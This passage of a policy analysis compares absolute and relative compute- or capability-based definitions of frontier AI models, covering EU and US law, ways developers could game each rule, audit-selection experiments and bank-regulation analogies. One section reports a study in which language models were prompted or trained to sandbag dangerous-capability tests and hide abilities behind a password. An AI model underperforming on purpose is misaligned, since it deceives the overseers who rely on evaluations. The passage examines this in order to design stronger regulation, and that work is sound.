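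LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal Commission note in February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. The note placed the criteria for systemic risk among the items to set aside, but it was unclear whether this ruled out adopting them that year. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that by April the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, and that tens of models were likely to pass it in the following months. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which simplified parts of the AI Act that July, did not change Articles 51 to 55.

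During this period, a developer planning a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP could read the threshold in the law but could not know whether it would still apply at release. That depended on what the EU did, whereas under a margin rule the developer would have had to predict its largest competitor's actions. Defenders of relative rules can fairly point out that absolute thresholds can change too.

American export controls on supercomputers had a similar history. In the 1990s and early 2000s, the rules defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* recounts that ordinary commercial machines soon passed the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly to avoid harming American manufacturers. Eventually the unit became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective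 at best.

This history only partly supports relative rules. A cutoff tied to the fastest machines on the market would have risen without officials having to keep raising it. But it would have used the same unit, and would have failed when that unit stopped reflecting what computers could do. A margin in training compute has the same weakness if progress increasingly comes from other sources.

Developers also usually get more warning of changes to an absolute threshold. Officials choose when a new threshold takes effect and can exempt models already in training. Under a relative definition, a rival's release changes the threshold on the day the rival chooses, unless the law delays the effect. However, officials can lower an absolute threshold and so cover a developer that was previously outside the law. A rival's release cannot do this when the threshold is set by a margin from the largest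 model to date, because a release can only raise that threshold.

### Writing a relative rule into American law

In its yearly review under SB 53, California's Department of Technology aims to keep the state's definition focused on models at the frontier. When considering changes, it must take into account whether developers can determine early, ideally before training, that they are covered, how simple that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria favor an absolute compute threshold, even though the aim of tracking the frontier is relative. A rule based on a compute margin from the leader can be simple, and outsiders can verify it if they have access to the leader's records, but it makes early determination difficult. A top-k rule based on capability also makes early determination difficult, and it is not simple to apply.

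Arnold and Bernardo commented on a draft report by a California expert group that listed similar criteria. They wanted to add several, including clarity and the ability to stay accurate over time. They rate compute as clear but less adaptable than measures of capability or risk. To make updates less surprising, they recommend reviews at predictable intervals, fixed procedures and a clause stating the law's purpose. Such a clause could limit future updates to models that are the most advanced in at least one domain or that substantially increase a named risk. Officials could then change the threshold without extending the law to models such as ordinary chatbots.

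Slow rulemaking is a serious obstacle at the federal level. An agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, collect and answer public comments, publish the final rule and wait at least 30 to 60 days before it takes effect. *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) reports estimates from several agencies that range from six months to more than four years. The average is 1.5 years at the Department of Transportation and 3.5 years at the Food and Drug Administration. White House review can add several months for economically significant rules. If the largest training runs grow four- to fivefold a year, they grow 8- to 11-fold in 1.5 years and 130- to 280-fold in 3.5. Minor updates may go faster, but an agency that used the full procedure for each new cutoff would publish figures that were already far out of date.

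Agencies can skip some of these steps for "good cause". One agency did this for decades when it set weekly limits on the volume of certain farm goods, because it could not predict the market and weather more than a month ahead. Van Arsdale and Frazier cite a 1992 court decision on this practice. Quarterly or half-yearly compute figures have a similar justification, since officials cannot know the leader's next training run in advance. Congress could also remove the doubt by writing a shorter procedure into the law.

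A federal regulation can adopt a private standard only in a specified version, without automatically including later changes, so an agency could not simply cover the top ten models on a private organization's regularly revised test. Congress can refer to a standard that changes. The statutory definition of a drug, for example, refers to the United States Pharmacopoeia, a reference book of drug standards, including its future editions. A statute could refer to a benchmark in the same way, although this would let the benchmark's owner influence who is covered. A formula based on the compute of the largest model probably avoids the restriction on agencies, because the rule stays the same when the number changes.

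Courts may also question an agency's power to fill in a vague relative definition. Until the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, federal courts had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, a doctrine known as Chevron deference. The Institute for Law & AI illustrates the change with a dispute about "small electric motors". The Department of Energy decided in 2010 that the term included motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers objected to including motors above one horsepower, but a court deferred to the department. Today the court would choose the better reading itself unless it found that Congress had delegated the decision to the department.

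If Congress regulated models "close to the most capable" without clearly authorizing an agency to define "close", an agency that set the margin at one order of magnitude could face the same challenge. Developers might then wait years to learn whether the margin was valid. Congress could prevent this by explicitly authorizing the agency to define the term or by putting the formula in the statute.

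A formula in the statute would also be safer from legal challenge if the Supreme Court tightened its limits on delegation. Congress now only has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. In a 2019 dissent, Justice Neil Gorsuch argued that Congress must make all the relevant policy decisions and leave agencies only the details. Measuring the largest model and dividing by ten is close to a detail, whereas choosing a new absolute threshold every two years involves more judgment.

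A narrow formula is hard to update. Suppose a new kind of model reached leading capabilities with little training compute. An agency that could only calculate a compute margin could not add a capability test, and even an agency with broad power to update the definition might lose a legal challenge. The Institute for Law & AI imagines such a case ten years after Congress sets up a licensing system, and thinks a court might demand clearer authorization for the expanded definition.

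### Publishing an official reference figure

A regulator could end most of developers' uncertainty about rivals by calculating the cutoff itself and publishing it on fixed dates. Developers would confidentially report the compute of their largest models. The regulator would apply the formula and announce, for example, that from 1 April to 30 September the law covers training runs of more than 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A developer could then compare its plans with a single number, as it does under an absolute threshold. International bank supervisors similarly publish the figures a large bank needs to work out its status.

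Kumar and Manning's three-month freeze is close to this proposal, but it applies to models trained during the period and doesn't specify what happens to a run that spans two periods. For developers to know before training whether they are covered, the figure in force when a run starts should apply to the finished model. K's release in the middle of developer 6's training run would then not affect whether developer 6 is covered.

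This certainty requires an older reference figure. If the regulator updates the figure every six months and a model comes out six months after its training starts, the figure is six to twelve months old at release, and nine months old on average. If the largest training runs grow four- to fivefold a year, a margin of one order of magnitude widens to about 1.5 orders in nine months. Under Kumar and Manning's assumptions, the rule would then cover 21 or 22 new models a year instead of 15.

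A drafter could allow for the delay by publishing a cutoff only half an order of magnitude below the leader. This would depend on a growth forecast, which relative rules were meant to avoid. If the largest runs stopped growing, as public estimates suggest they nearly did after Grok 3, the rule would cover only about seven new models a year. The error would not build up over time, as it would under a schedule of fixed increases, because the regulator would recalculate the cutoff from the actual leader every six months.

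Publishing the cutoff could also reveal trade secrets. If everybody knows that the cutoff is a tenth of the largest model's compute, rivals can work out from a cutoff of 20 × 10^26 FLOP that somebody has used 200 × 10^26. If that model is still internal, they would learn that a much larger model exists, and perhaps guess whose it is. The regulator could round the cutoff down to the nearest figure beginning with 1, 2 or 5. A published cutoff of 20 × 10^26 would then show only that the largest model used between 200 and 500 × 10^26, but the rule would cover a few more models. Basing the cutoff on the average of the three largest models would make the largest model's compute even harder to infer.

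The regulator would need the power to demand figures for internal models, but it could not compel a foreign developer with no business in its territory to provide them. It would have to estimate the compute of that developer's models or leave them out. Developers should be able to rely on the published number even if it later turns out to be wrong, so that an error by the regulator or a false report by the leading developer does not put others in breach of the law.

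The EU already has some of what it would need to publish a threshold regularly. The Commission receives compute figures from every developer that notifies it, and Article 51(3) lets it change the threshold. It is also considering forecasts that combine information from across the industry on compute, algorithmic efficiency and data, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*. These forecasts are meant to help it anticipate where capabilities are heading, but the same information could be used to set the threshold.

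An official figure would help less with a capability rule. The regulator could publish a set of tests and the score above which the rule covers a model, so developers would no longer have to test their rivals' models. But a developer would still learn its own score only during or after training. A law could therefore base early duties, such as notification and protection of the model's parameters, on a published compute figure, and use the score only for duties that begin at release.

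## How developers could game each kind of definition

A developer that can predict a cutoff can plan around it. Under an absolute threshold, it can only do this by changing its own model or the way it counts compute. Under a relative definition, it has more strategies available because its status also depends on what its rivals train, release and report. Careful counting rules block most of these strategies without adding much burden. Hiding a training run and deliberately scoring badly on a test are harder to stop, because officials first have to discover facts that only the developer knows.

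### How comparing rivals changes their incentives

Most economic theory about comparing competitors concerns pay. In a rank-order tournament, which Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen analyzed in 1981, an employer pays workers according to who produced the most, whatever amount each of them produced. Suppose that worker i's output is:

q_i = e_i + c + u_i

Here e_i is the worker's effort, c is a shock that affects everyone, such as a bad season, and u_i is individual luck. When the employer compares workers i and j, the shared shock cancels:

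q_i − q_j = (e_i − e_j) + (u_i − u_j)

In 1982 Bengt Holmström showed that comparing workers is useful only if they face common shocks. Otherwise, a comparison just makes one worker's pay depend on another's luck.

General algorithmic progress raises every developer's scores, so more models pass a fixed score each year, but the gaps between models stay roughly the same. Because a relative rule depends on those gaps, it doesn't respond when every model becomes more dangerous at once.

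In a tournament, where workers compete for prizes based on rank, they can agree to work less hard, since the ranking stays the same if everyone cuts their effort equally. They can also win by sabotaging a colleague's work. A regulatory ranking changes both incentives because a high rank brings duties instead of a prize. A developer near the cutoff wants its rivals to look stronger than they are, so it has no reason to sabotage them, and it may want to make its own model look weaker.

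Because customers pay for the best model, a company competing for the lead would lose far more by holding its model back than it would save on safety reports. Developers near the cutoff have the most reason to game a definition, because a small change is enough to escape it. Heavier duties would tempt more developers to do so, for instance if each release needed government approval that took months.

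### Absolute thresholds

The simplest strategy is to stop training just below the compute threshold. If the largest training runs grow four- to fivefold a year, a developer that planned to use 2 × 10^26 FLOP but stops just short of a 10^26 threshold gives up about half a year of growth in compute. One that planned to use ten times the threshold would give up 17 to 20 months of growth, which few leading companies would accept.

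Heim and Koessler see little harm in developers using less compute to stay below a threshold, because with the same design and training method, a model trained with less compute is less capable and so usually less risky. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, is more critical. American law also applies stricter rules to larger banks, but banks generally want to grow, even if some shrink their balance sheets at year-end to improve their regulatory position. AI developers already want to use less compute for the same result, so a threshold strengthens that incentive.

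Heim and Koessler are right that a developer loses capability when it cuts its training run to stay under a threshold, but the loss shrinks over time. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every nine months, a developer that stays just under 10^26 FLOP for three years can then train a model as capable as one that would have taken 16 × 10^26 FLOP at the start. Its rivals will have improved too, but its model will have passed the level of ability that the threshold originally represented.

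A developer can also train as planned and describe the training differently. Cohere pointed out that a system combining several separately trained models could count as one large model or as several small ones. It also warned that developers might limit the biological data in training to avoid the much lower threshold that President Biden's 2023 order set for biological models. Developers could also merge models. According to Hyperdimensional, the Japanese company Sakana AI combined existing open models, without training a new one from scratch, into a model that beat each of them on benchmarks. A developer could therefore train two models with 0.6 × 10^26 FLOP each and merge them, although the result might not match a single model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

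Moving compute into later stages of training is more plausible, since developers already do it for technical reasons. In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised counting only the main training run, but that would now miss a lot of compute because companies such as OpenAI rely more on later training. The EU AI Act also counts later stages, and its Recital 111 includes the compute used to generate synthetic data (training data produced by another model).

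A developer can use distillation to avoid any compute rule, absolute or relative, by training a large model, keeping it internal and selling a small one trained on its output. The developer still has to train the large model, so this helps only if the law doesn't cover unreleased models. Distilling somebody else's large model is much cheaper and makes business sense even without a law to avoid. Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data, as the EU does, adds the compute for running the large model but not the compute for training it.

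### Margins in compute

Under a margin rule, a very large run by the leader takes its followers' models out of the definition, as the 400 × 10^26 FLOP version of K did in the invented example. The followers pay nothing for this, but they cannot easily bring it about. To free a developer whose largest model used 30 × 10^26 FLOP from a margin of one order of magnitude, they would have to finance a run of more than 300 × 10^26 FLOP, which would cost far more than complying with a reporting law.

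The leader has more to gain from hiding a large run than from advertising it. Suppose developer 1 trains K with 200 × 10^26 FLOP without telling anyone, even the regulator. K then escapes supervision, and the cutoff stays at 5 × 10^26 FLOP instead of rising to 20 × 10^26, so developers 3 and 4 keep duties that they should have lost. Under an absolute threshold, hiding K would still let it escape supervision but would not affect the other developers' duties. Understating K's compute would not help developer 1 under that threshold unless it reported less than 1/200 of the true figure.

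Developer 1 cannot sell a model that it hides, so complete concealment works only for models it uses internally. The computing cluster is also hard to hide. At the chip's rated speed, K would take about two million Nvidia A100s running for a full year, or far fewer of the newer, faster chips. Suppliers of chips and electricity would know that a cluster of that size existed, but they might not know how much of its time went to one training run rather than to serving customers, especially if the company owned its data centers.

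A developer just above the cutoff would benefit if the regulator discovered the hidden run, so it has reason to report any evidence it hears of, perhaps from engineers who have changed jobs. But it also has reason to spread exaggerated rumors about the leader, so the regulator should change the cutoff only after checking the evidence.

Publishing the cutoff on fixed dates also lets developers time their runs to avoid it. If the cutoff doubles every six months and a run is judged by the cutoff in force when training starts, a developer planning a run between one and two times the current cutoff can wait for the next announcement and fall below the new one. Waiting sets the developer back by up to six months, about as much as halving the size of the run would. Small developers with flexible plans might find this worthwhile, and they would be among the least important to supervise.

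### Rules based on capability

A developer whose model would score just above the cutoff can try to make it score lower. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues showed that this is technically possible. They prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do worse on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping up their performance on harmless general ones. They also trained models to hide particular abilities unless the user entered a password. The experiments do not measure how often developers do this.

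How much a developer loses by deliberately scoring low depends on the test. A low score on a well-known coding or science benchmark drives customers away, so a company would have to show the regulator a weaker model than the one it sells. Doing badly on a test of knowledge about biological weapons doesn't hurt sales and may even look reassuring. Developers therefore have the most reason to underperform on tests of harmful abilities, which measure danger more directly than general scores do.

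The best evidence on gaming a ranking of AI models comes from a case where companies wanted to rank high. Chatbot Arena is a public website where a user enters a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site calculates each model's score from its wins and losses, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million of these contests, which involved 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

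"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 study of the Chatbot Arena ranking, found that some companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, or 43 counting those tested for a separate ranking of models that handle images. Between January and March 2025, Google tested 10 and academic laboratories tested none.

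To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in internal tests, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

The organizers disputed both the fairness complaint and the size of the effect. According to LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, any company could submit as many versions as it liked, subject to capacity, and the error ranges of the identical copies overlapped. Singh and colleagues had also simulated the gain from testing many versions, and reported about 100 points from ten versions and about 50 from twenty, which are hard to reconcile. According to *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned critique, the gain from identical copies is a tenth of the claimed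 level, and the simulated result depends entirely on how much the scores are assumed to vary.

Much of the disagreement over how much a developer gains by testing several versions and choosing the best comes from whether the versions differ. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 27 about 2. For identical copies, error ranges of roughly 20 points either way imply a standard deviation of about 10, so choosing the best of ten gains about 15 points. If the versions differ and their scores have a standard deviation of 30, the gain is about 46. Companies do test versions that differ, so the advantage in practice is probably larger than the critics' figure for identical copies.

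If a law imposed duties on high scorers, a developer could use the same freedom to submit its worst result, and the expected drop would be just as large. A regulator would therefore need to ban the withdrawal of scores, as Singh and colleagues recommend for the leaderboard. They also suggest limiting each provider's private versions, for example to three at a time.

A leading developer can distort a capability margin without intending to. Singh and colleagues trained a model on a fixed amount of data and raised the share that came from the Arena from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on a test built from Arena questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited gains on other tasks. Suppose developer 1 trains K toward the benchmark in this way and raises its score from 94 to 97. The cutoff under the six-point rule rises from 88 to 91, and B, C and D drop out, leaving only K and A. Developer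 1 has to comply either way, and the higher score helps it sell K. This problem is likely to be common because companies already have commercial reasons to optimize for well-known tests.

### Top-k rules

Under a top-k rule, a company can fill the list with versions of one model. In the invented example, a top-three rule by compute covers A, B and C. If developer 1 releases two fine-tuned versions of A and each counts separately, they rank just above A, and B and C drop off the list. Fine-tuning costs little compared with the original training, and developer 1 could probably use one safety report for all three versions with minor changes.

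Developer 2 gains the most, because B escapes supervision at no cost to it. Developer 1 gains only if it wanted C to escape supervision too, for instance because C is an open-weight model that would be hard to supervise. Deliberate crowding is therefore not very likely, unless a place on the list becomes a mark of quality that companies want to deny their rivals. Accidental crowding is much more likely, since companies often release several versions of a model for ordinary commercial reasons.

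Submitting extra copies of a model can also change a ranking based on noisy scores. According to *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026), one extra copy could raise some models by an average of about eight places on three specialized leaderboards. These leaderboards had fewer than 30 votes for each pair of models, and many scores were close together. The gain mostly disappeared for the best models, partly because they had few places left to climb. Scores near the top may also be further apart, which would make a top-three or top-ten list harder to manipulate in either direction than the middle of the ranking.

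A developer could instead delay a release until a rival takes the last covered place. If developer 6 has finished a model trained with 25 × 10^26 FLOP, that model would rank third today but fourth after K's release. The value of waiting depends on whether the regulator updates the ranking after release. If it does, a developer in tenth place that releases at once would lose its duties when the next larger model arrives. In the simplified model used earlier, about 13 new models a year enter the top ten when the largest run grows 4.1-fold annually, or one roughly every four weeks. By waiting, the developer would give up about four weeks of sales to avoid about four weeks of duties and any report due at release. If models keep the status they had at release, the same delay spares the developer those duties for as long as it sells the model.

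Rivals might also agree on when to release their models. This cannot shorten the list, because some model always holds each place, but companies could take turns or one could pay another to go first. Competition authorities would probably treat such an agreement as a cartel, and each participant would be tempted to break it by releasing early to win customers. An unspoken understanding among three or four companies that watch one another closely is harder to rule out.

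### Counting rules that block each strategy

| Strategy | Counting rule | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping just below a cutoff | None, but officials can designate individual models | Requires case-by-case judgment |
| Splitting or merging models | Add up the compute of all components | May overstate the risk of some combined systems |
| Moving compute to later stages | Count all compute used to improve the model before release | Depends on the developer's records |
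| Distilling from a larger model | Count unreleased models and synthetic data | Misses most of the benefit when the larger model belongs to someone else |
| Freeing followers with one large run | Measure from the average of the three largest models, or add a buffer | The cutoff follows the leader less closely |
| Hiding a run | Require a report before training and count internal models | A false report goes unnoticed without inspection |
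| Underperforming, or submitting the worst of several results | Record every result and use the highest, including public scores | Some harmful abilities have no public test |
| Filling places with versions of one model | Give each model family, or each developer, one place | Officials must define a family |
| Delaying a release | Use the list in force when training began, or recheck after release | Developers can delay the start of training instead |

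Most of these rules are also useful under an absolute threshold; only the averaged reference and the limit of one place per model family address problems that relative definitions create. A limit of one place per developer would prevent crowding more simply than a limit per family, because ownership is easier to establish than similarity between models. But it would exclude a company's second-best model even if that model outranked every rival's.

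### Choosing whom to inspect by rank

A regulator can't detect false figures through any counting rule, so it has to inspect developers' records. It can carry out only a few thorough inspections a year. Ranking can also be used to choose which developers to inspect, and economists have tested this approach in laboratory experiments.

With random inspections, companies often find it cheaper to cheat. *Improving Audit Mechanisms for Environmental Information Disclosure Programs* (Oestreich, 2012) gives the example of Ontario, whose environment ministry could inspect about 5,000 of at least 125,000 sites a year, or 4%. If reporting pollution honestly costs a company $10,000 and the fine for underreporting is $100,000, the expected fine is $4,000.

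*Environmental compliance through endogenous audit mechanisms* (Gilpatric, McKee and Vossler, 2009) describes two ways to make companies compete to avoid inspection. In the tournament version, a regulator that can inspect k of N companies chooses the k whose reports look lowest, after allowing imperfectly for differences in output. In the yardstick version, a company's chance of inspection rises with the gap between its report and the average of the others. These resemble a top-k rule and a margin rule, respectively. In theory, both produce more honest reports than random inspection, even where random inspection would produce no honest reporting. *Regulatory enforcement with competitive endogenous audit mechanisms* (Gilpatric, Vossler and McKee, 2011) tested these rules in the laboratory, and Oestreich reports that the results broadly confirmed the theory.

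Cason, Friesen and Gangadharan ran a fuller experiment in *Regulatory Performance of Audit Tournaments and Compliance Observability* (2014, published in the *European Economic Review* in 2016). They put 120 students into groups of five for 25 rounds. In each round, each student chose an output between 0 and 40, which earned the student money but imposed a cost on the whole group. Students then reported their output, truthfully or not, and paid a fee for each reported unit. A computer inspected two students in each group and fined them for any output they had hidden. In half the groups, it chose the two at random. In the others, it estimated each student's output, with a random error of up to 17 units either way, and inspected the two with the largest gaps between estimate and report.

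Students hid about 15 units on average under random inspection and about 4 under the tournament, compared with the 21 and 8.9 that theory had predicted. In either version, a student who reports one more unit avoids the risk of a fine on that unit. In the tournament, the extra unit also makes an inspection less likely, by about 3 percentage points when everybody behaves alike. Competition did not make more students honest, since 70 to 90% still underreported in a typical round.

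Later experiments show that the regulator needs good independent estimates of the true figures for this to work. In *A competitive audit selection mechanism with incomplete information*, Fišar, Krčál and colleagues (2025) gave 200 participants random incomes to declare for tax. When the chance of an audit depended on how low a declaration was compared with others in the group, participants declared on average about 63 out of an income of about 100, against 53 under random audits. But people with low incomes were audited more often than people with high incomes, and total revenue was not significantly higher than under random audits. When the chance of an audit instead depended on undeclared income, to represent a regulator with good independent estimates, declarations rose to 71 and revenue was significantly higher than under random audits.

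The same problem would arise if an AI regulator inspected the developers that reported the least compute. It would mostly visit small companies that had used little, and seldom a large company that had reported only half the compute of a huge training run. The regulator would need its own estimates of each developer's compute, based for example on chip purchases and electricity use. Such estimates are imprecise, so ranking developers by the gap between estimated and reported compute would work only for large discrepancies.

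The experiments provide little evidence about collusion among a handful of companies. Cason and colleagues kept the same five students together for 25 rounds, but the students could not talk to one another and earned about $20 each on average. AI developers have years to learn one another's habits, and their staff move between companies. Goeschl, Oestreich and Soldà (2021) acknowledge in *Competitive vs. Random Audit Mechanisms in Environmental Regulation* that companies could use information about their rivals to collude. In their experiment, with 131 participants in groups of three, competitive audits raised honest reporting whether or not participants knew one another's true figures. But the researchers mixed the groups after each of the seven rounds, which made lasting cooperation almost impossible.

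Participants in the tournament experiments by Gilpatric and colleagues and Cason and colleagues also faced the same rules and had the same opportunities, whereas AI developers are very unequal. A competition has less effect on a company that expects to be inspected whatever it reports. A sharp cutoff can also backfire. In Oestreich's model of two companies, giving the whole inspection budget to the one with the lower report leads to more pollution than random inspection, while giving that company a larger share, but not all, leads to less. A regulator with six large developers and money for two inspections could therefore give every developer some chance of inspection, and a higher chance the more suspicious its report looked.

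These results support ranking developers that the law already covers, but not using rank to decide which developers it covers. In the experiments, participants could avoid inspection by reporting more honestly, which is what the regulator wants. Under a top-k rule on compute, a developer could avoid duties by training a smaller model, waiting for a rival to train a larger one, or hiding a training run, and only the first might improve safety.

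## What banks and stock indices show about relative and rank-based rules

Most relative definitions of frontier AI are still proposals, so nobody has seen how developers respond to one over several years. Finance has used relative and rank-based rules for longer. International bank supervisors have compared the largest banks with one another since 2011, the European Central Bank (ECB) has supervised the top three banks in each participating country since 2014, and the Russell stock indices have sorted American companies by rank since the 1980s.

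### A bank's share of a global total

The failure of a very large bank can damage the whole financial system, so after the 2008 crisis supervisors from the main financial centers agreed to identify global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs. These banks must fund themselves with more shareholders' equity than other banks so that they can absorb larger losses.

To choose them, the Basel Committee, the supervisors' international standard-setting body, adds up the business of a sample of large banks and calculates each bank's share. It does this for about a dozen indicators in five categories: size, links with other financial firms, services that would be hard to replace, complexity and cross-border activity. Each category counts for 20%. If x is the bank's amount for indicator j, X is the sample's total for that indicator and w is its weight, the score is:

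score = 10,000 × Σ w_j × (x_j / X_j)

A bank with 3% of the sample's total size gets 300 points for the size indicator. A bank becomes a G-SIB when its overall score reaches 130, which corresponds to an average share of 1.3%. The Basel Committee fixed that cutoff using data for the end of 2012. National supervisors can also use their judgment to add a bank that scores below it. A few banks dominate the market for services that are hard to replace, and the Basel Committee caps the score for that category at 500, or 100 points after weighting.

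This rule measures each bank against the total, while a margin rule measures it against the leader. It limits the number of banks covered but does not fix it, as a top-k rule would. The scores of all banks in the sample add up to at most 10,000, so no more than 76 can reach 130. If business were spread so evenly that every bank had less than 1.3%, the rule would cover none.

A bank's score can change even if the bank does not. A simplified example is a bank with €1.25 trillion in assets that is scored only on size.

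| Situation | Bank's assets | Sample total | Score | G-SIB? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | €1.25 trillion | €100 trillion | 125 | No |
| Other banks shrink by €5 trillion | €1.25 trillion | €95 trillion | 132 | Yes |
| Other banks grow by €5 trillion | €1.25 trillion | €105 trillion | 119 | No |

Exchange rates have a similar effect. The committee converts all amounts to euros, so a stronger dollar raises the scores of American banks. Correcting one bank's figures also changes the total, and therefore every other bank's score. Banks therefore have to publish accurate figures in the quarter after the committee completes its calculation.

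The Financial Stability Board, which publishes the list of covered banks for the G20, has named between 28 and 30 every year since 2012. It named 29 in November 2026, the same number as a year earlier, according to Yicai's *2026年全球系统重要性银行名单出炉 我国五大银行分组保持不变* (2026). Most of the indicators grew significantly in money terms over those years, so cutoffs in euros would have covered more banks. The number could still have changed, though. According to the BIS, which hosts the committee, the average score of G-SIBs has fallen since 2013 while that of other banks in the assessment has risen.

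The framework also contains a fixed threshold, which has had the familiar problem of capturing too many banks. The sample for the total consists mainly of the 75 largest banks, but any other bank with more than €200 billion in exposures must also report data, although its figures do not enter the total. Raising that threshold to €350 billion would spare 24 of these additional banks, or 60% of them (Walker, 2026, *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting*). This implies that the additional group has about 40 members, more than the list of G-SIBs.

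A similar rule for AI would cover every model with at least a certain share of the compute used for all recent models. The ten invented models used 122.6 × 10^26 FLOP in total, so a 5% share gives a cutoff of 6.1 × 10^26 and covers A to D. If K is then released with 400 × 10^26, the cutoff rises to 26 × 10^26, and the rule covers K, A and B, from two developers. A margin of one order of magnitude would cover only K and A, both from developer 1. The share rule is less sensitive to a jump in the leader's compute because the total also includes other models. It requires figures for more models than a margin does, but small models hardly affect the cutoff, since the five smallest on the list account for only 7% of the total.

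### Why the United States fixed its coefficients

The US Federal Reserve adopted the Basel score in 2015 to decide which American banks are G-SIBs. It calculates each G-SIB's surcharge, the extra equity the bank needs, using both the Basel score and a second score of its own, and applies the larger result. Under the Basel score, the surcharge is 1% of risk-weighted assets (assets adjusted for risk) for banks between 130 and 229 points. It rises by half a percentage point for each further 100 points up to 2.5%, and more steeply above 529 points.

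The American score uses most of the same indicators, but not the moving total. Each bank multiplies its own amounts by coefficients c that stay the same from year to year:

score = Σ c_j × x_j + funding score

The Federal Reserve derived the coefficients from the average global totals for the end of 2012 and 2013. The funding score replaces the category for services with few substitutes. It measures how much the bank relies on short-term borrowing from other financial firms and large investors, who may withdraw their money quickly in a crisis.

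Predictability was the main reason for fixing the coefficients. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) explains that with fixed coefficients, a bank's score would depend only on its own business, not on that of a group of foreign competitors. A bank could work out how much selling a division would lower its surcharge and plan its capital around that. In the table above, the bank's score would stay at 125 in all three rows.

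The drawback of fixed coefficients is that the score rises whenever the amounts do. If every bank grew by 20%, the Basel score of the bank in the table would stay at 125, but its score with fixed coefficients would rise to 150. Something similar happened after 2019, when the pandemic and the government's response to it expanded bank balance sheets. Between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, the American scores of the eight US G-SIBs rose by 18% in total, while their Basel scores fell by 3%.

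The Board had promised in 2015 to review the framework periodically. It published changes in 2023, which it has since decided to withdraw, and a new proposal in March 2026. The new proposal would divide the coefficients by 1.2 to close the gap that had opened between the two scores. If a bank gets all of its 600 points from the indicators with fixed coefficients, its score would fall to 500 and its surcharge from 3% to 2.5%.

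After that, the coefficients would fall each year in line with the three-year average growth of the American economy in current prices. A bank that grew as fast as the economy would keep the same score. If average growth turned negative, the coefficients would not rise, because raising capital requirements in a recession could make it worse. In the terms used earlier for AI thresholds, the Board would replace an absolute measure with an indexed one. It also asked for comments on indexing to consumer prices alone, which usually rise more slowly than the economy grows. Another option it raised for comment was updating the coefficients from the latest global totals, which would make the American score relative again.

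The Board argues that systemic risk is "inherently a relative concept". A bank that grows more slowly than the economy becomes less important to it, even if its assets increase. But the proposal uses the Basel score to judge how far the American score has drifted, and the Basel score would have stayed flat even if the whole sector had become more dangerous since 2019. Indexing to the economy is less exposed to this problem because it compares banks with something outside the banking sector. If all the large banks grew faster than the economy, their scores would rise together.

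The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest American banks, argues that economic growth has raised surcharges without any increase in systemic importance. Its analysts Campbell, Flowers and colleagues (2026) say in *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal* that the proposal would correct only part of this effect. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, strongly opposes the proposal's one-time cut and wants capital requirements for G-SIBs raised.

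Banks also disagree about the funding score. It currently divides a bank's short-term funding by its risk-weighted assets, so of two banks with the same funding, the one with more risk-weighted assets gets the lower score. The Board wants to stop dividing by risk-weighted assets. JPMorganChase and Bank of America raised concerns about the change, while Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley supported it, according to Volkova's *Clash of titans* (2026). AI developers would have similar reasons to argue over the choice of benchmark or how a law counts compute, since each choice moves some companies up and others down.

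On 1 December 2026, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that the Board expected to complete the surcharge rule shortly, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Schroeder (2026) reports in *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year* that Bowman expected a vote on the wider package of capital rules that month. The following day, Walker (2026) reported in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* that six American banks faced higher surcharges under the domestic rules than under the Basel ones, by a record margin.

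It took more than ten years to correct coefficients that had drifted by about 20%. Bowman also testified that some other dollar thresholds in the Federal Reserve's rules had not changed in four decades. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, a fixed compute figure drifts by 20% in six or seven weeks. The Board could tolerate that drift for the sake of predictability and correct it later, but an AI regulator that did the same would have a badly outdated rule within a year or two. Indexing the figure to the economy would not help much, since training compute grows far faster.

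### Shrinking at the end of the year

For most indicators, the score uses a bank's figures for a single day, normally 31 December. A bank can therefore lower its score by reducing its business shortly before that date and rebuilding it in January, which supervisors call window dressing.

The gain can be large. Suppose a bank has €1.4 trillion of the €100 trillion total, or 140 points. If it cuts its assets by 10% for the reporting date, its score falls to 126 and it is no longer a G-SIB. With €500 billion in risk-weighted assets, it avoids a 1% surcharge, or €5 billion in equity. Derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else such as an interest rate, are especially easy to reduce briefly.

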